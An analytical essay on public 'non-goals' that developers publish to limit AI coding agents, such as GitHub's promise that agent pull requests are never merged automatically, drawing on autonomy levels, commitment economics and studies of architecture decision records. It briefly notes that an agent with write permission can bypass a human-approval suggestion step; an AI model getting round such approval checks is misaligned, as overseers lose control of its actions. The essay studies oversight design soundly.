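# Public non-goals as a limit on AI agent autonomy

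## What is a public non-goal, and what could it limit in an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools over many steps to carry out a task. It might read a bug report, edit a program, run the tests and propose a fix. Developers sometimes publish limits on what they will let their agents do. In February 2026 GitHub, the site where programmers store and discuss code, announced a preview of Agentic Workflows, which uses agents for routine work on software projects. The agents can propose changes to the code as pull requests, which take effect only when someone merges them. GitHub told users that "pull requests are never merged automatically, and humans must always review and approve."

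That sentence is a public non-goal, a published, dated statement that a developer will not build, ship or permit something, although it plausibly could. Software engineers use the word "non-goal" in design documents. Industrial Empathy's *Design Docs at Google*, which describes how Google's engineers plan a system before coding it, defines non-goals as "things that could reasonably be goals" but that the team has chosen not to pursue. Leaving out ACID compliance, a set of guarantees that keep database transactions reliable, would count, but "The system shouldn't crash" would not, because nobody would want a crash. The engineers' sense is weaker than the one needed here, because a team that lists ACID compliance as a non-goal may still pick a design that provides it, if that doesn't interfere with its goals. An agent that merged code would have broken GitHub's sentence even if that ability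 were a by-product that took no extra work.

The *Non-Goals* page for Horizon EDA, a program for designing circuit boards, gives an example of a plain refusal. It rules out an autorouter, a tool that draws the board's connections by itself, on the grounds that a good one takes a lot of work and rarely helps with small and medium-sized boards.

Disclaimers are easy to mistake for refusals. In July 2026 GitHub described a feature that lets agents suggest changes to a project's issue list for a person to approve, and warned that approvals are "a workflow convenience, not a security control." An agent with permission to change issues can skip the suggestion and apply the change. GitHub was telling users which protection they lack, without promising anything about its own conduct. A document's title doesn't reliably distinguish disclaimers from refusals. One software project's security file is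 titled *Non-Goals* but consists mostly of disclaimers, such as "We do not claim perfect jailbreak prevention" (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model around its rules).

A postponement comes with a condition for ending it. *Document Intentional Non Goals*, a short guide for software maintainers, says an entry should include the signal that would justify reopening the question. The guide's sample entry leaves out one way of configuring a tool "for now", until somebody has a deployment that requires it. This is honest, but the entry no longer limits anything once that condition is met.

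A developer that has published nothing about merging code has not promised that its agent won't do it, even if the agent never has. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents under 45 headings each. The researchers wrote "None found" where they could find no public information and "None" only where they had confirmed that a feature was absent. According to the project's website, developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclose no internal safety results, which leaves open how much testing they do.

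### Where developers write them down

The engineers who will build a system write its design document, share it with their team and sometimes defend it before senior colleagues. At Google, most of these documents live in Google Docs, where outsiders can't read the text or its history. The engineers should update the document until the system ships, but Industrial Empathy concedes that people are bad at this and that later changes pile up in separate files. An architecture decision record (ADR) is a short file, kept with the code, that records one decision, its reasons, its consequences and its status. Anyone who can change the code can usually change the record. Teams customarily mark an old record as superseded and write a new one, and in an open-source project the version history keeps every earlier wording public.

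A project's maintainers write its open roadmap, which lists what they plan to build and, less often, what they will not take on. Outsiders can propose edits, but only people with merge rights can accept them. When the roadmap is kept in the project's repository, so are its old versions. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has a document that rules things out in this way, and Apache Magpie has set out principles for agents in its *RFC-AI-0004*.

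A usage policy is a provider's set of rules on what customers may do with its models. The provider writes it and can change it alone, and customers accept it as a condition of service. Some providers keep earlier versions or a log of changes on their own sites, but for others, readers depend on web archives. A promise is a versioned commitment only if people can compare its dated earlier texts with the current one, which they can't do from a web page the company has overwritten.

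Safety frameworks are AI developers' published documents on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. The company writes and amends its own framework, normally under a new date or version number, and earlier versions often remain available. Many of the promises are if-then commitments to apply a safeguard, or stop, if a stated condition is met. Some of those conditions concern autonomy. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use a model's ability to complete certain long tasks by itself, such as AI research, as a risk threshold. They object to the pass-or-fail form. An agent that can earn money only after a user clicks "approve" fails a test of earning money alone, yet it is about as risky as an agent that passes.

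Frameworks also tend not to address individual products. Leon Staufer, lead author of the Index, told the University of Cambridge that developers publish "broad, top-level safety and ethics frameworks" but little evidence about the risks. Only four of the 30 agents in the Index had an agent-specific system card, which is a report on a system's design and testing.

### Five levels of autonomy

Autonomy is the extent to which an agent acts without a person directing or approving its steps. Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and can do so separately from its capability. For example, a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. If Feng and colleagues are right, a developer can promise to limit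 autonomy without promising to build a less capable model, which makes such promises much more plausible.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. For example, a coding assistant asked to fix a bug could have the same model and tools at every level.

At level 1, where the user is the operator, the programmer plans and writes the repair. The assistant completes a line or summarises a file when asked, and takes no action the programmer hasn't approved. Only a refusal of all AI help would stop the assistant at this level.

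At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The programmer and the assistant agree on a plan, split the work and proceed in parallel, and the programmer can edit the assistant's work or take it over at any time. A project that rejects agent-written code would stop the assistant at this level. Willison (2026) reports that SQLite, a widely used database engine, includes the line "SQLite does not accept agentic code" in its instructions for agents. The project's human developers will look at a concise pull request as a proof of concept, then rewrite the change themselves.

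A level 3 assistant plans and carries out the fix itself, consulting the programmer on preferences or on facts it lacks. The programmer can pause it and ask for changes but may have no way to take over. Scientific Python, a community that publishes guidance for research software, offers projects a template policy that would block this arrangement. The policy says a human must have directed the tool and reviewed every line, and must be able to explain the change.

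With the user as approver (level 4), the assistant consults the user only when it can't resolve something alone, such as a missing password or an action that needs a signature. It delivers a finished pull request and waits for approval. A non-goal against agents opening pull requests would prevent this, and the Scientific Python policy has one for fully autonomous agents. GitHub's rule for its own coding assistant, Copilot, is milder. In projects that require approvals, the user's approval of a Copilot pull request doesn't count towards the required number, so another reviewer must approve it. Feng and colleagues worry that approval at this level becomes rubber-stamping. This would also weaken non-goals, because a developer can technically keep a promise of human approval even when people approve work without reading it.

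At level 5 the user only observes. The assistant writes the fix, merges it and moves on to the next bug, while the programmer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. GitHub's February sentence would rule this out. So would the rule "The bot never merges" in chrisleekr's *What the bot will and won't do*, the documentation for a small open-source bot that works on pull requests. An automatic check in that project fails any new build whose source contains a command to merge. The developer says that another rule, against calling a particular merge function, is documented but that nothing enforces it while the bot is running.

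Real products can operate at more than one level. The AI Agent Index places business agents at levels 1 to 2 while a customer is designing them and at levels 3 to 5 once the customer has deployed them. Browser agents run at levels 4 to 5, and chat agents at levels 1 to 3. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent operates. Testers would first let the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then add human help in stages until it reached a chosen score. The least help it needed to reach that score would determine its level. New tools or a new setting would void the certificate. No such scheme backs the non-goals above, so readers have to work out which level a promise rules out, and for whom.

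### Building, shipping and permitting

Whom a non-goal applies to depends on whether it rules out building, shipping or permitting something. The chrisleekr rule is about building. The bot should contain no code that merges, and anyone can check this by reading the source. GitHub's February sentence was about shipping, or what customers would receive. A company can keep such a promise while its own staff use what it has promised not to sell. SQLite's rule is about permitting. It governs what other people do, so its effect depends on how well the project can detect breaches and how willing it is to act on them.

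A developer can also keep a promise about what it ships while its customers undo the effect. In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, the agent can only read the project by default, and any changes go through separate, restricted steps. But GitHub tells users that they can change these defaults, give the agent direct permission to write, or add their own steps. Customers also choose whether to require a named reviewer's approval before anything happens, so they can run something close to level 5 despite the cautious defaults.

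### When a promise constrains

A promise constrains a developer if the developer had a reason to break it and did not, or broke it and suffered consequences. Counting kept promises doesn't show whether they constrained anyone, because developers can choose promises that are easy to keep. The same problem arises with treaties. States comply with most of the treaties they sign, and some scholars had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied with the example of a school board member who wants to cut music budgets. She finds no more wrong notes at concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75 percent, than in a district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the under-rehearsed orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States can likewise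 choose treaties that are easy to comply with, and developers have at least as much freedom in choosing their non-goals.

Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a tariff agreement between two countries, two periods of retaliation for cheating are enough to sustain a 5 percent tariff cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Shallow promises need almost no enforcement, so a record of keeping them is little evidence that anyone would keep a deep one.

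A second difficulty is that those who sign may have intended to behave that way anyway. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, raised this problem about an International Monetary Fund commitment that earlier research had credited with changing states' behavior. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen for states likely to comply and constrain them, so evidence of screening doesn't rule out constraint. That seems logically right, but showing constraint still requires finding cases where the promise conflicted with the developer's interest.

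Horizon EDA's autorouter is not such a case, because the project gives up nothing by leaving out a feature that, by its own account, would be laborious and of little use. Whether an agent developer gives anything up depends on the baseline. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating what would have happened anyway from either the state of affairs at signing or the trend before it. If the baseline is the state of affairs at signing, a developer whose agent can't yet be trusted to merge gives up nothing by promising to keep a human approving every merge. If the baseline is the trend, the developer appears to give up more, because the AI Agent Index found levels of autonomy rising as new agents came out.

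The test probably misses some real effects. Maintainers write non-goals partly to avoid repeating the same debate, and an effective one may discourage people from even requesting the feature. The non-goal would then seem to have had no effect, because there would be no recorded temptation to break it. But the record would look the same if nobody had ever wanted the feature, so an outsider can't credit non-goals that discouraged every request without also crediting those that nobody wanted to break.

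GitHub was tempted to break its February promise within ten weeks. On 19 April 2026 Copilot drafted a proposal for a feature in Agentic Workflows that would merge a pull request once it had passed a list of checks. Peli de Halleux, who had co-written the February announcement, insisted that the feature must never merge into a project's default branch, the main line of its code, or into any protected branch. GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the product's reference documentation, now lists merging as an experimental option and warns that workflows may "merge pull requests automatically" and that review requirements depend on the customer's settings. GitHub dropped its "never" once it had a use for the feature, and there is no sign that this harmed the company. The exclusion of the default branch is better evidence of restraint, although ordinary engineering caution would explain it as well as the February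 promise does.

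## Why would a promise bind someone who can rewrite it?

GitHub could drop its "never" because it had written the word and could replace it. Most public non-goals can be changed the same way, since whoever makes the promise also edits the page it appears on. Economists and political scientists have worked on this problem since the 1950s, mostly using house buyers, governments and savers as examples. In their accounts, a promise changes a later choice only if something makes the promise harder to break, such as a penalty or another person's veto.

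A commitment device is an arrangement by which someone penalizes or rules out one of their own later choices. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains how people can gain by giving up some of their options in this way. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who wants to convince the seller that he won't pay more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little if the seller knows he would rather pay more than lose the house. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total. A seller who knows about the bet can then either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

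Schelling noticed that the seller can get around the bet by finding the third party and offering a modest sum to release the buyer. A contract like this moves the negotiation to someone else, so it works only if that person is hard to reach or has little reason to give way. In another version, the buyer acts for a board that has authorised $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. The equivalent for a public non-goal is an amendment rule, which sets out how a published commitment can be changed and who can block the change. Unlike the buyer, a developer who can edit the text alone doesn't need anyone else's agreement to drop the commitment.

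Reputation can sometimes replace the bet. If paying more would ruin the buyer's standing, loudly declaring that he won't may be enough to commit him. Schelling added that other people must know both what he promised and what he finally did. Publishing a non-goal makes the promise public, but it doesn't let outsiders see what the agent does, especially if the code is closed or the agent runs inside a customer's own systems.

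### Time inconsistency

Schelling's buyer wants a concession from an opponent, but a developer who promises that its agent won't merge code usually wants users to trust the agent. The developer may not be tempted to break the promise until users already trust the agent.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the standard account of this problem, which economists call time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce now but will no longer be the best to carry out once other people have acted. For example, a government may want nobody to build houses on a flood plain, but if houses were built there anyway, it would want to protect them with dams and levees. It can announce that it will never protect them, but people who understand its motives will build their houses and wait for the levees. A law against building on the plain would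 solve the problem. Similarly, a government wants inventors to expect a patent monopoly, but once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everybody use it.

Kydland and Prescott put this into a model with two periods. Let S measure how well things turn out for society, x1 and x2 be what the public does in each period, and π1 and π2 be the government's policies. What the public does in period 1 depends partly on the policy it expects in period 2. A planner who chose both policies at the start would take that into account, which adds the following term to the calculation for π2:

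∂X1/∂π2 × (∂S/∂x1 + ∂S/∂x2 × ∂X2/∂x1)

X1 and X2 are the public's decision rules. The part before the bracket measures how much the expected later policy changes the public's early behaviour, and the bracket measures how much that change matters to society. By period 2 the early behaviour is in the past, so a policymaker who does what is best at that point leaves the term out. The result matches the original plan only if the expected policy had no influence on early behaviour or the influence didn't matter to society.

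This can happen even when everyone is honest and far-sighted. A developer could sincerely promise that a human will approve every merge, and cautious companies could adopt its agent for that reason. Once those companies depend on the agent and would find it hard to leave, the developer might gain more from customers who want full automation than it would lose by disappointing the cautious ones. Companies that foresee this will trust the promise less from the start, so a developer that intends to keep its word has a reason to want the promise to be hard to break.

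Kydland and Prescott's remedy was to have policymakers follow rules that are simple, so that any departure is obvious, and slow to change except in an emergency. They suggested, for example, that Congress could legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years. "The bot never merges" is simple enough that a violation would be obvious, but a promise of appropriate human oversight probably isn't. None of the non-goals described so far includes a delay. A developer could add one by announcing changes six months before they take effect, which would give customers time to leave.

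### Hard and soft commitments

*Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009), a review of research on commitment devices, places them on a scale from hard to soft. A hard commitment carries a material penalty for breaking it or makes breaking it impossible, while breaking a soft one damages reputation or self-respect. A savings account whose holder loses the interest after a missed payment is fairly hard, and an ordinary account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation" is soft. A promise on a company's website is also soft, unless a contract or a law penalizes breaking it. The chrisleekr bot's automatic check for merge commands is a little harder, although the developer could delete it.

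Economists understand hard commitments better than soft ones. Bryan and colleagues found very little satisfactory theory of soft commitments, even though these seem to be more common. They wondered why people don't treat soft commitments as cheap talk, meaning statements that people can make or break without consequence.

Scholars of international relations use a different distinction, between tying hands and sinking costs. According to *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997), a leader ties their hands by creating audience costs, which are penalties the public at home will impose if the leader backs down. A leader sinks costs by paying up front, for instance by mobilising troops. In the pure case, money already spent shows that the leader cares but gives them no further reason to follow through. Fearon found that leaders in his model do better on average by tying their hands,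 although this makes war more likely.

A published non-goal ties a developer's hands to the extent that users would punish a breach. An expensive audit before launch is mostly a sunk cost, since the money is spent whether or not the developer keeps its promise. Slantchev (2005) pointed out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that some actions do both. Mobilisation costs money whatever happens, and it also improves the chance of winning a war. Designing an agent so that merging would require a substantial rebuild is comparable, because it takes work at the start and adds more if the developer changes its mind.

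### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let B be what the developer gains by breaking the promise and K the cost of rebuilding the product to do so. The developer can break the promise secretly or amend the text openly. A secret breach has a chance p of being noticed and costs C if it is, so its expected cost is pC. Open amendment costs A, which might include angry customers, bad publicity and the effort of getting a change approved. The developer will choose the cheaper route, so the promise holds only if

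B < K + the smaller of pC and A

Suppose B = 10, p = 0.5, C = 30, A = 4 and K = 2. A secret breach would cost K + pC = 17, which is more than the developer's gain of 10. Amending the text would cost only K + A = 6, so the developer amends it and gains 4 overall. A bigger scandal, even one with C = 300, wouldn't change this, because C doesn't affect the cost of amending. The promise would hold if A were above 8, since amending would then cost more than the developer gains.

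If a rival then ships the forbidden feature, customers may start to leave, and B might double to 20. Amending would then leave the developer 14 ahead. Even if the developer couldn't amend the text, a secret breach would leave it 3 ahead. Both A and pC would have to exceed 18 for the promise to hold.

| Situation | B | pC | A | Cheapest way out, including K | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
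| Starting case | 10 | 15 | 4 | 6 | Amends the text |
| Version history makes amendment routine | 10 | 27 | 2 | 4 | Amends the text |
| A rival ships the feature | 20 | 15 | 4 | 6 | Amends the text |
| Rival ships, but amendment is hard | 20 | 15 | 25 | 17 | Breaks the promise secretly |
| Rival ships, amendment is hard, and readers can see the version history | 20 | 27 | 25 | 27 | Keeps the promise |

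Version history raises p, from 0.5 to 0.9 in the table, because readers can compare the product with the earlier wording and catch a developer that quietly rewrites the page. This doesn't change the developer's choice in the starting case, where a secret breach was already the worse option. When amendment is hard, the higher p leads the developer to keep the promise instead of breaking it.

Version history can also lower A. After a dozen dated revisions, one more may look like ordinary maintenance, and the developer can cite its changelog as evidence of openness. If A falls from 4 to 2, the least the developer can lose by escaping the promise falls from 6 to 4. If escaping it would gain the developer 5, the promise held before but no longer does. Version history could instead raise A if customers or journalists watch it and object to each change. A changelog is therefore weak evidence of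 how well a developer's promises hold unless one also knows how readers reacted to earlier amendments.

GitHub took the open route and suffered no visible harm, so in terms of the model its A was close to zero.

### Two field experiments

Two experiments in the Philippines tested hard commitments, which the person could not simply amend. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank and randomly assigned 1,777 of its current or former clients to three groups. The 842 clients in the first group were to be offered a new savings account called SEED (Save, Earn, Enjoy Deposits). Another 466 received a visit encouraging them to save, without the offer, and the remaining 469, a control group, received no visit. SEED paid the same interest as an ordinary account, but clients who opened one couldn't withdraw their money until they reached a date or balance they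 had chosen, and they couldn't change that choice later. The bank made exceptions only for medical emergencies, deaths in the family and moves out of the area, and required documents as proof.

Of the 710 clients who got the offer, 202 (28 percent) opened an account. After twelve months, bank savings had grown by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more in the SEED group than in the control group, counting clients who turned the account down. That difference was about 81 percent of what clients had saved beforehand, but it was significant only at the 10 percent level, and the average gain over clients who received just the visit was not significant. The evidence was firmer for the share of clients who increased their savings, which was 10 percentage points higher in the SEED group than in the control group and about 6 points higher than among those who got only the visit.

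Much of the effect came from a minority of clients. Half of the accounts never grew beyond the opening deposit of 100 pesos. J-PAL's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, a summary of the trial, estimates that SEED helped about 10 percent of the treatment group save more. A client saving towards a target balance could also have got around the rules by borrowing the missing amount from a friend for five minutes, unlocking the account and paying the friend back. Ashraf and colleagues saw no sign that anyone did.

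Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts*, checked the bank's records after two and a half years and found that the gain had shrunk to 33 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Even clients who had used the account heavily stopped using it after the first year. The researchers suggested that the bank might have to prompt people to set a new goal. A developer's promise about one version of a product could similarly lapse when the next version comes out, without anyone deciding to abandon it.

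*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a harsher arrangement, called CARES, on smokers who might want to quit. Participants paid money into a savings account and took a urine test six months later. Those who passed got the money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Only 11 percent of the smokers offered CARES accepted, but the whole group offered it was 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test. If the offer helped only those who accepted, about 27 in every 100 of them passed because of it. The effect persisted in surprise tests at twelve months, when the deposits were no longer at stake.

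According to Bryan and colleagues, who drew on an earlier version of the study, the average participant had about $11 in the account after six months. People who quit had nearly four times as much at stake as people who didn't. The larger penalty may have helped them quit, but smokers who expected to succeed may also have deposited more.

Dean Karlan worked on both experiments and co-wrote the review. Giné and colleagues disclosed that Karlan is president of stickK.com, a company that offers commitment contracts, and that Zinman is on its research advisory board. These ties are less worrying than they would be if the results relied on self-reports, because bank balances and urine tests are hard to misread in a favourable direction.

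### Promises without a penalty

Most public non-goals are not backed by a deposit, so evidence about soft commitments is more relevant. The best evidence in the review concerns Save More Tomorrow, in which American employees agree to put part of their future pay rises into a pension. They can leave at any time by filling out a form. At one firm, only 3 of 162 participants left before their second pay rise, and over 85 percent were still enrolled after the fourth. Employees chose whether to join, so the participants may have been unusually keen to save, but the scheme still shows that people can stick to a plan that is easy to abandon.

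Inertia probably explains much of this. Participants had to act to stop saving, and most never got round to it. A non-goal benefits from inertia too, since not building a feature takes no effort, but a software company employs people to think of features to add.

New Year's resolutions have a poorer record. Bryan and colleagues cite a study of 3,000 people who made resolutions in 2007. Of these, 52 percent were confident they would succeed, and 12 percent did. The 12 percent figure has no comparison group, so the resolutions may still have helped a little.

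Savings clubs come closer to a public promise. Members meet regularly, pay into a common pot and take turns receiving it, and anyone who stops paying faces the others' anger. "You can't save alone," one Kenyan member explained. But a club may also help its members keep money away from their relatives, and a missed payment leaves less in the pot, so these promises aren't purely soft. Bryan and colleagues concluded that soft commitments needed much more research. None of these examples isolates the effect of making a promise public, and none of the savers was losing customers to a competitor by keeping their word.

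### From persons to firms

Self-respect can hold a smoker to a vow because the person who would break it is the person who made it. It binds a company less well, because the next chief executive may have opposed the promise from the start and can blame its failure on a predecessor. Kydland and Prescott observed that a change of administration immediately alters what people expect of future policy, and a change of management should do the same for a company's promises. Reputation binds a company better than self-respect does, because customers may go on holding the company responsible whoever runs it.

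An organisation also has an advantage over a person who wants to be bound, because it can divide authority among its own members instead of finding somebody else to hold the key. Schelling's examples include union officials who stir up their members before wage talks so that they can't accept less, and American diplomats who negotiate under a law that Congress won't have time to change. A developer could require its board, or a group of outside maintainers, to approve any change to a non-goal. This raises A for whoever is chief executive at the time.

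How well a promise binds depends partly on who can veto a change to it. In Schelling's house example, the bet fails if the third party will release the buyer for a small payment. Investors would be worse holders of the veto than that third party, because they would profit from the breach and so might release the developer for free. A board that answers to investors has the same weakness, unless it has some other duty to uphold the promise. Schelling imagined institutions that specialise in holding such contracts and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. The outside certifier of autonomy levels that Feng and colleagues proposed could fill this role if no single developer supplied much of its income.

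Competition is the biggest obstacle to applying the savings and smoking results to firms. Bryan and colleagues restricted their definition of a commitment device to cases where the risk of failure comes from the people making the commitment, rather than from prices or other people. They also excluded promises made to influence others. Their definition therefore leaves out a non-goal published to win customers, as well as one that fails because a rival shipped the feature. Competition can double a developer's B in a week, while a neighbour lighting up doesn't double a smoker's cravings, or at least not in the same way.

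A developer can prepare for this by making its promise conditional, for example by refusing to ship merging unless a competitor does. Such a promise is more honest than a "never" that the company would abandon under pressure, but it stops limiting anyone when the temptation is strongest. Companies can also withdraw an unconditional promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Competitors gain by exposing a breach, which raises p, but this doesn't discourage a company from openly amending its promise.

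Schelling argued that a union dealing with many employers can stake its reputation more convincingly than an employer dealing with one union, because a concession in one negotiation would hurt the union in all the others. By this reasoning, a company that makes many promises to many customers has more to lose from breaking one than the developer of a small bot does. But customers who depend on a large company for other services may not leave over one broken promise.

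### The selection problem

People readily promise not to do things they never meant to do, as von Stein warned about states and treaties. In the model, this is the case where B is smaller than K, so the feature isn't worth building and the developer keeps its promise even if A and C are both zero.

It is hard to tell whether a commitment constrains people or only attracts those who would have behaved that way anyway. Clients who opened SEED accounts presumably differed from those who refused them, so comparing the two groups would have mixed the account's effect with those differences. Ashraf and colleagues instead randomised the offer and compared everyone assigned to receive it with everyone who wasn't. Developers decide for themselves whether to publish a non-goal, and no such comparison exists for them.

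Serious self-binding also seems to be rare. Theories of time inconsistency imply that people should want to restrict their own choices, but Laibson (2015) called this prediction problematic "since we see so little of it in the economy." Most people offered SEED or CARES turned it down. If few people want to be bound, a promise that someone makes freely and often is more likely to require little sacrifice.

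People who want to be bound may not bind themselves tightly enough. Bryan and colleagues describe an experiment in which student workers had 21 days to finish three tasks. Students who could set their own binding deadlines did better than those with only a final deadline, but students given evenly spaced deadlines did best. A developer that sincerely wants to limit itself could likewise write a non-goal with too many exceptions.

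Defenders of public promises can reply that a promise may be useful without constraining anyone. Users who need an autorouter can read on Horizon EDA's page that they should choose another program. Customers can similarly learn from a non-goal which developers have no interest in automating merges, and they may care more about what the agent will do than about why.

Whether the promise carries this information depends on what it costs to make falsely. Suppose two developers can each attract customers worth R by promising never to ship merging, and that K = 2 and A = 4 for both. The first would gain 1 from the feature and will never build it. The second would gain 10 and expects to build it soon. The first will make the promise for any positive R. The second would have to pay 4 to amend the text later, so it will make the promise only if R is above 4. When R is below 4, customers can tell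 the developers apart by seeing who has promised. When R is above 4, both promise and customers learn nothing, so a promise that is cheap to amend stops being informative once customers value it highly.

Fearon reached a stronger result for states. Leaders in his model never bluff, because they don't create costs for themselves and then back down when challenged. He acknowledged that real leaders sometimes bluff and that his model doesn't explain why. Slantchev found that bluffing becomes possible once a single action both sinks costs and ties hands. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that political scientists now usually treat commitment and signalling as alternative ways an institution can affect behaviour. A non-goal could do either, but the information it signals goes out of date more easily than the commitment. Suppose a customer picks a developer because it has no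 reason to automate merging. If a rival's success later gives the developer a reason, the customer can no longer use the old promise to predict what the developer will do, and only the cost of breaking or amending that promise can still hold the developer back.

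## Do software teams follow the design decisions they record?

A team that records a design decision in its own repository is only very weakly committed to following it. But in an open-source project, outsiders can compare the record with the code, whereas they can rarely check a company's promises against what it does. Architecture decision records (ADRs) therefore offer some evidence on whether developers follow the decisions they record.

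### How a record works

Michael Nygard proposed the architecture decision record (ADR) in *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), an essay on the software company Cognitect's blog that is itself laid out as an ADR. He worried that programmers who join a project and can't learn the reason for a puzzling choice would have to accept or reverse it blindly, either of which could harm the project.

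An ADR has five parts and fits on a page or two. The title is a short phrase with a number that the team never reuses. The context describes the pressures on the team in neutral terms, and the decision starts with "We will". The status is "proposed" until the team agrees and "accepted" afterwards. The consequences include the bad ones. Here is an invented record for a project whose coding agent can open and merge pull requests:

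> ADR 14: No merging by the coding agent
>
> Context: The agent opens about 30 pull requests a week, and its account has permission to merge them. Reviewers find a serious mistake in roughly one in ten.
>
> Decision: We will not let the agent merge its own changes. A maintainer will review and merge each one.
>
> Status: Accepted, 2 March 2026.
>
> Consequences: A second reader will catch some mistakes. Fixes will wait when the maintainers are busy.

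Suppose that by September the agent makes fewer mistakes and the maintainers are tired of approving spelling corrections. One of them writes ADR 22, "Agent may merge documentation fixes", with the status "proposed". Once the others agree, they change its status to "accepted" and the status of ADR 14 to "superseded by ADR 22", leaving the rest of ADR 14 unchanged. According to *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), a guide on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, a team should never reopen or change an accepted record. That way, the files show what the team decided and how long each decision applied.

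This custom preserves the history of a decision but doesn't make the decision harder to reverse. Nygard didn't intend it to, because he wanted later programmers to reverse old choices knowingly once circumstances had changed. The format doesn't specify who must agree to a new record or how long it must stay open for comment. Projects can add such rules, as Apache Magpie does by requiring a vote to amend its principles for agents. Without them, a maintainer can replace ADR 14 with an hour of writing if no colleague objects.

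### How many teams keep records

*Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects* (Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues, 2023) found 921 GitHub repositories with at least one architecture decision record (ADR). Adoption was low but grew every year, and most repositories used Nygard's template. About half held only one to five records, which Buchgeher and colleagues took as a sign that teams had tried ADRs without fully adopting them. Where teams used ADRs more systematically, two or more people wrote them over a longer period.

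In *Context Matters*, Gupta, Feitosa and Dhar (2026) cleaned the same dataset and kept about 4,500 records from 750 repositories, an average of six each. Fewer than 2 percent of the repositories had more than 25. They attribute the low counts to incentives, because the person who writes a record has to do the work immediately, while most of the benefit goes to future maintainers. That seems plausible, but a short list doesn't prove that a team stopped recording decisions, since a small project may make only four worth recording.

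The timing of records is a bigger problem for anyone measuring compliance. In *Architecture Decision Records*, Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) examined 5,800 ADRs from the 921 repositories and found that about 63 percent were already marked "accepted", or an equivalent, when they were opened. Some of these teams may have debated the decision elsewhere first. Others may have been describing existing code, which would match the record even if the record had never influenced anyone.

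Keeling and Fairbanks (2022) argue that writing architecture decision records (ADRs) subtly changes how developers behave, and that one result is "better follow through on decisions." Santana Junior and colleagues found mostly small correlations between ADR practices and measures of quality, such as the time a project takes to resolve issues. This doesn't refute Keeling and Fairbanks's claim, because a team can resolve issues slowly while following every decision it has recorded.

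### Comparing the records with the code

Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) tested compliance more directly in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*. They started from Buchgeher's 921 repositories, of which 882 were still available. They kept the largest quarter by lines of code, then dropped the projects with the fewest commits (saved changes), which left 166. They also required each record to follow a recognised template and to be in the same place as when Buchgeher's team found it, which left 980 files from 109 projects. The location requirement alone removed 255 files. If teams had deleted some of those files because they no longer followed the decisions in them, the remaining sample would overstate compliance.

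The language model Marco-o1 split the files into 1,471 decisions. Su and colleagues removed those with a status such as "rejected" or "superseded", which left 1,317. For each one, a search program retrieved the five fragments of source code that most resembled the decision. Marco-o1 then used these fragments and the record to classify the code as compliant, non-compliant or insufficient to tell. Three other models (Mistral-Nemo, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1) received the same material plus Marco-o1's answer, and were prompted to agree or disagree with it.

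The models rated 58.2 percent of the decisions as followed and 17.1 percent as not followed, and labeled the other 24.7 percent impossible to judge from the code. Excluding that last group, they rated about 77 percent as followed. The models' agreement scored 0.724 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Showing the other models Marco-o1's answer probably raised this score.

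The researchers checked a sample of 305 decisions by hand. Marco-o1's answers matched theirs on 91.1 percent, and those of Llama 3.1, the least accurate model, on 82.9 percent. The researchers found a mistake by the models in 92 of the 305 cases. Marco-o1 did worst on decisions that the researchers thought the code couldn't settle, recognising only 69 percent of them. All four models had under 15 billion parameters, so a leading model from late 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would still have only five fragments to go on. The protocol gave the human reviewers the same input as the models, so the accuracy figures measure how well the models read the fragments, not whether the search found the right ones.

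The 17.1 percent figure is a poor estimate of how often teams break their decisions. Su and colleagues counted decisions marked "proposed" or work in progress as accepted, so a team could appear to violate an idea it had never adopted. They also told Marco-o1 to answer "not compliant" when the code fragments showed no trace of the decision, even though the evidence might be elsewhere in the project. The search covered only source code, but teams often set up servers and deployment through configuration files. Decisions about infrastructure and deployment made up 39 of the 92 cases with mistakes.

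Removing superseded decisions makes sense in a study of compliance, but it also removes the cases in which a team openly changed its mind. The study covers unannounced departures from decisions that still stand, so it can't show how often teams avoid following a decision by writing a new one.

### Why a ban is harder to check

ADR 14 is a "ban decision", one that explicitly excludes a technology or pattern. *One Size Fits All?* (Nogueira, Silva and Conte, 2026) describes ban decisions as one of four classes of architectural decision. Su and colleagues don't report separate results for bans, and their method is poorly suited to them.

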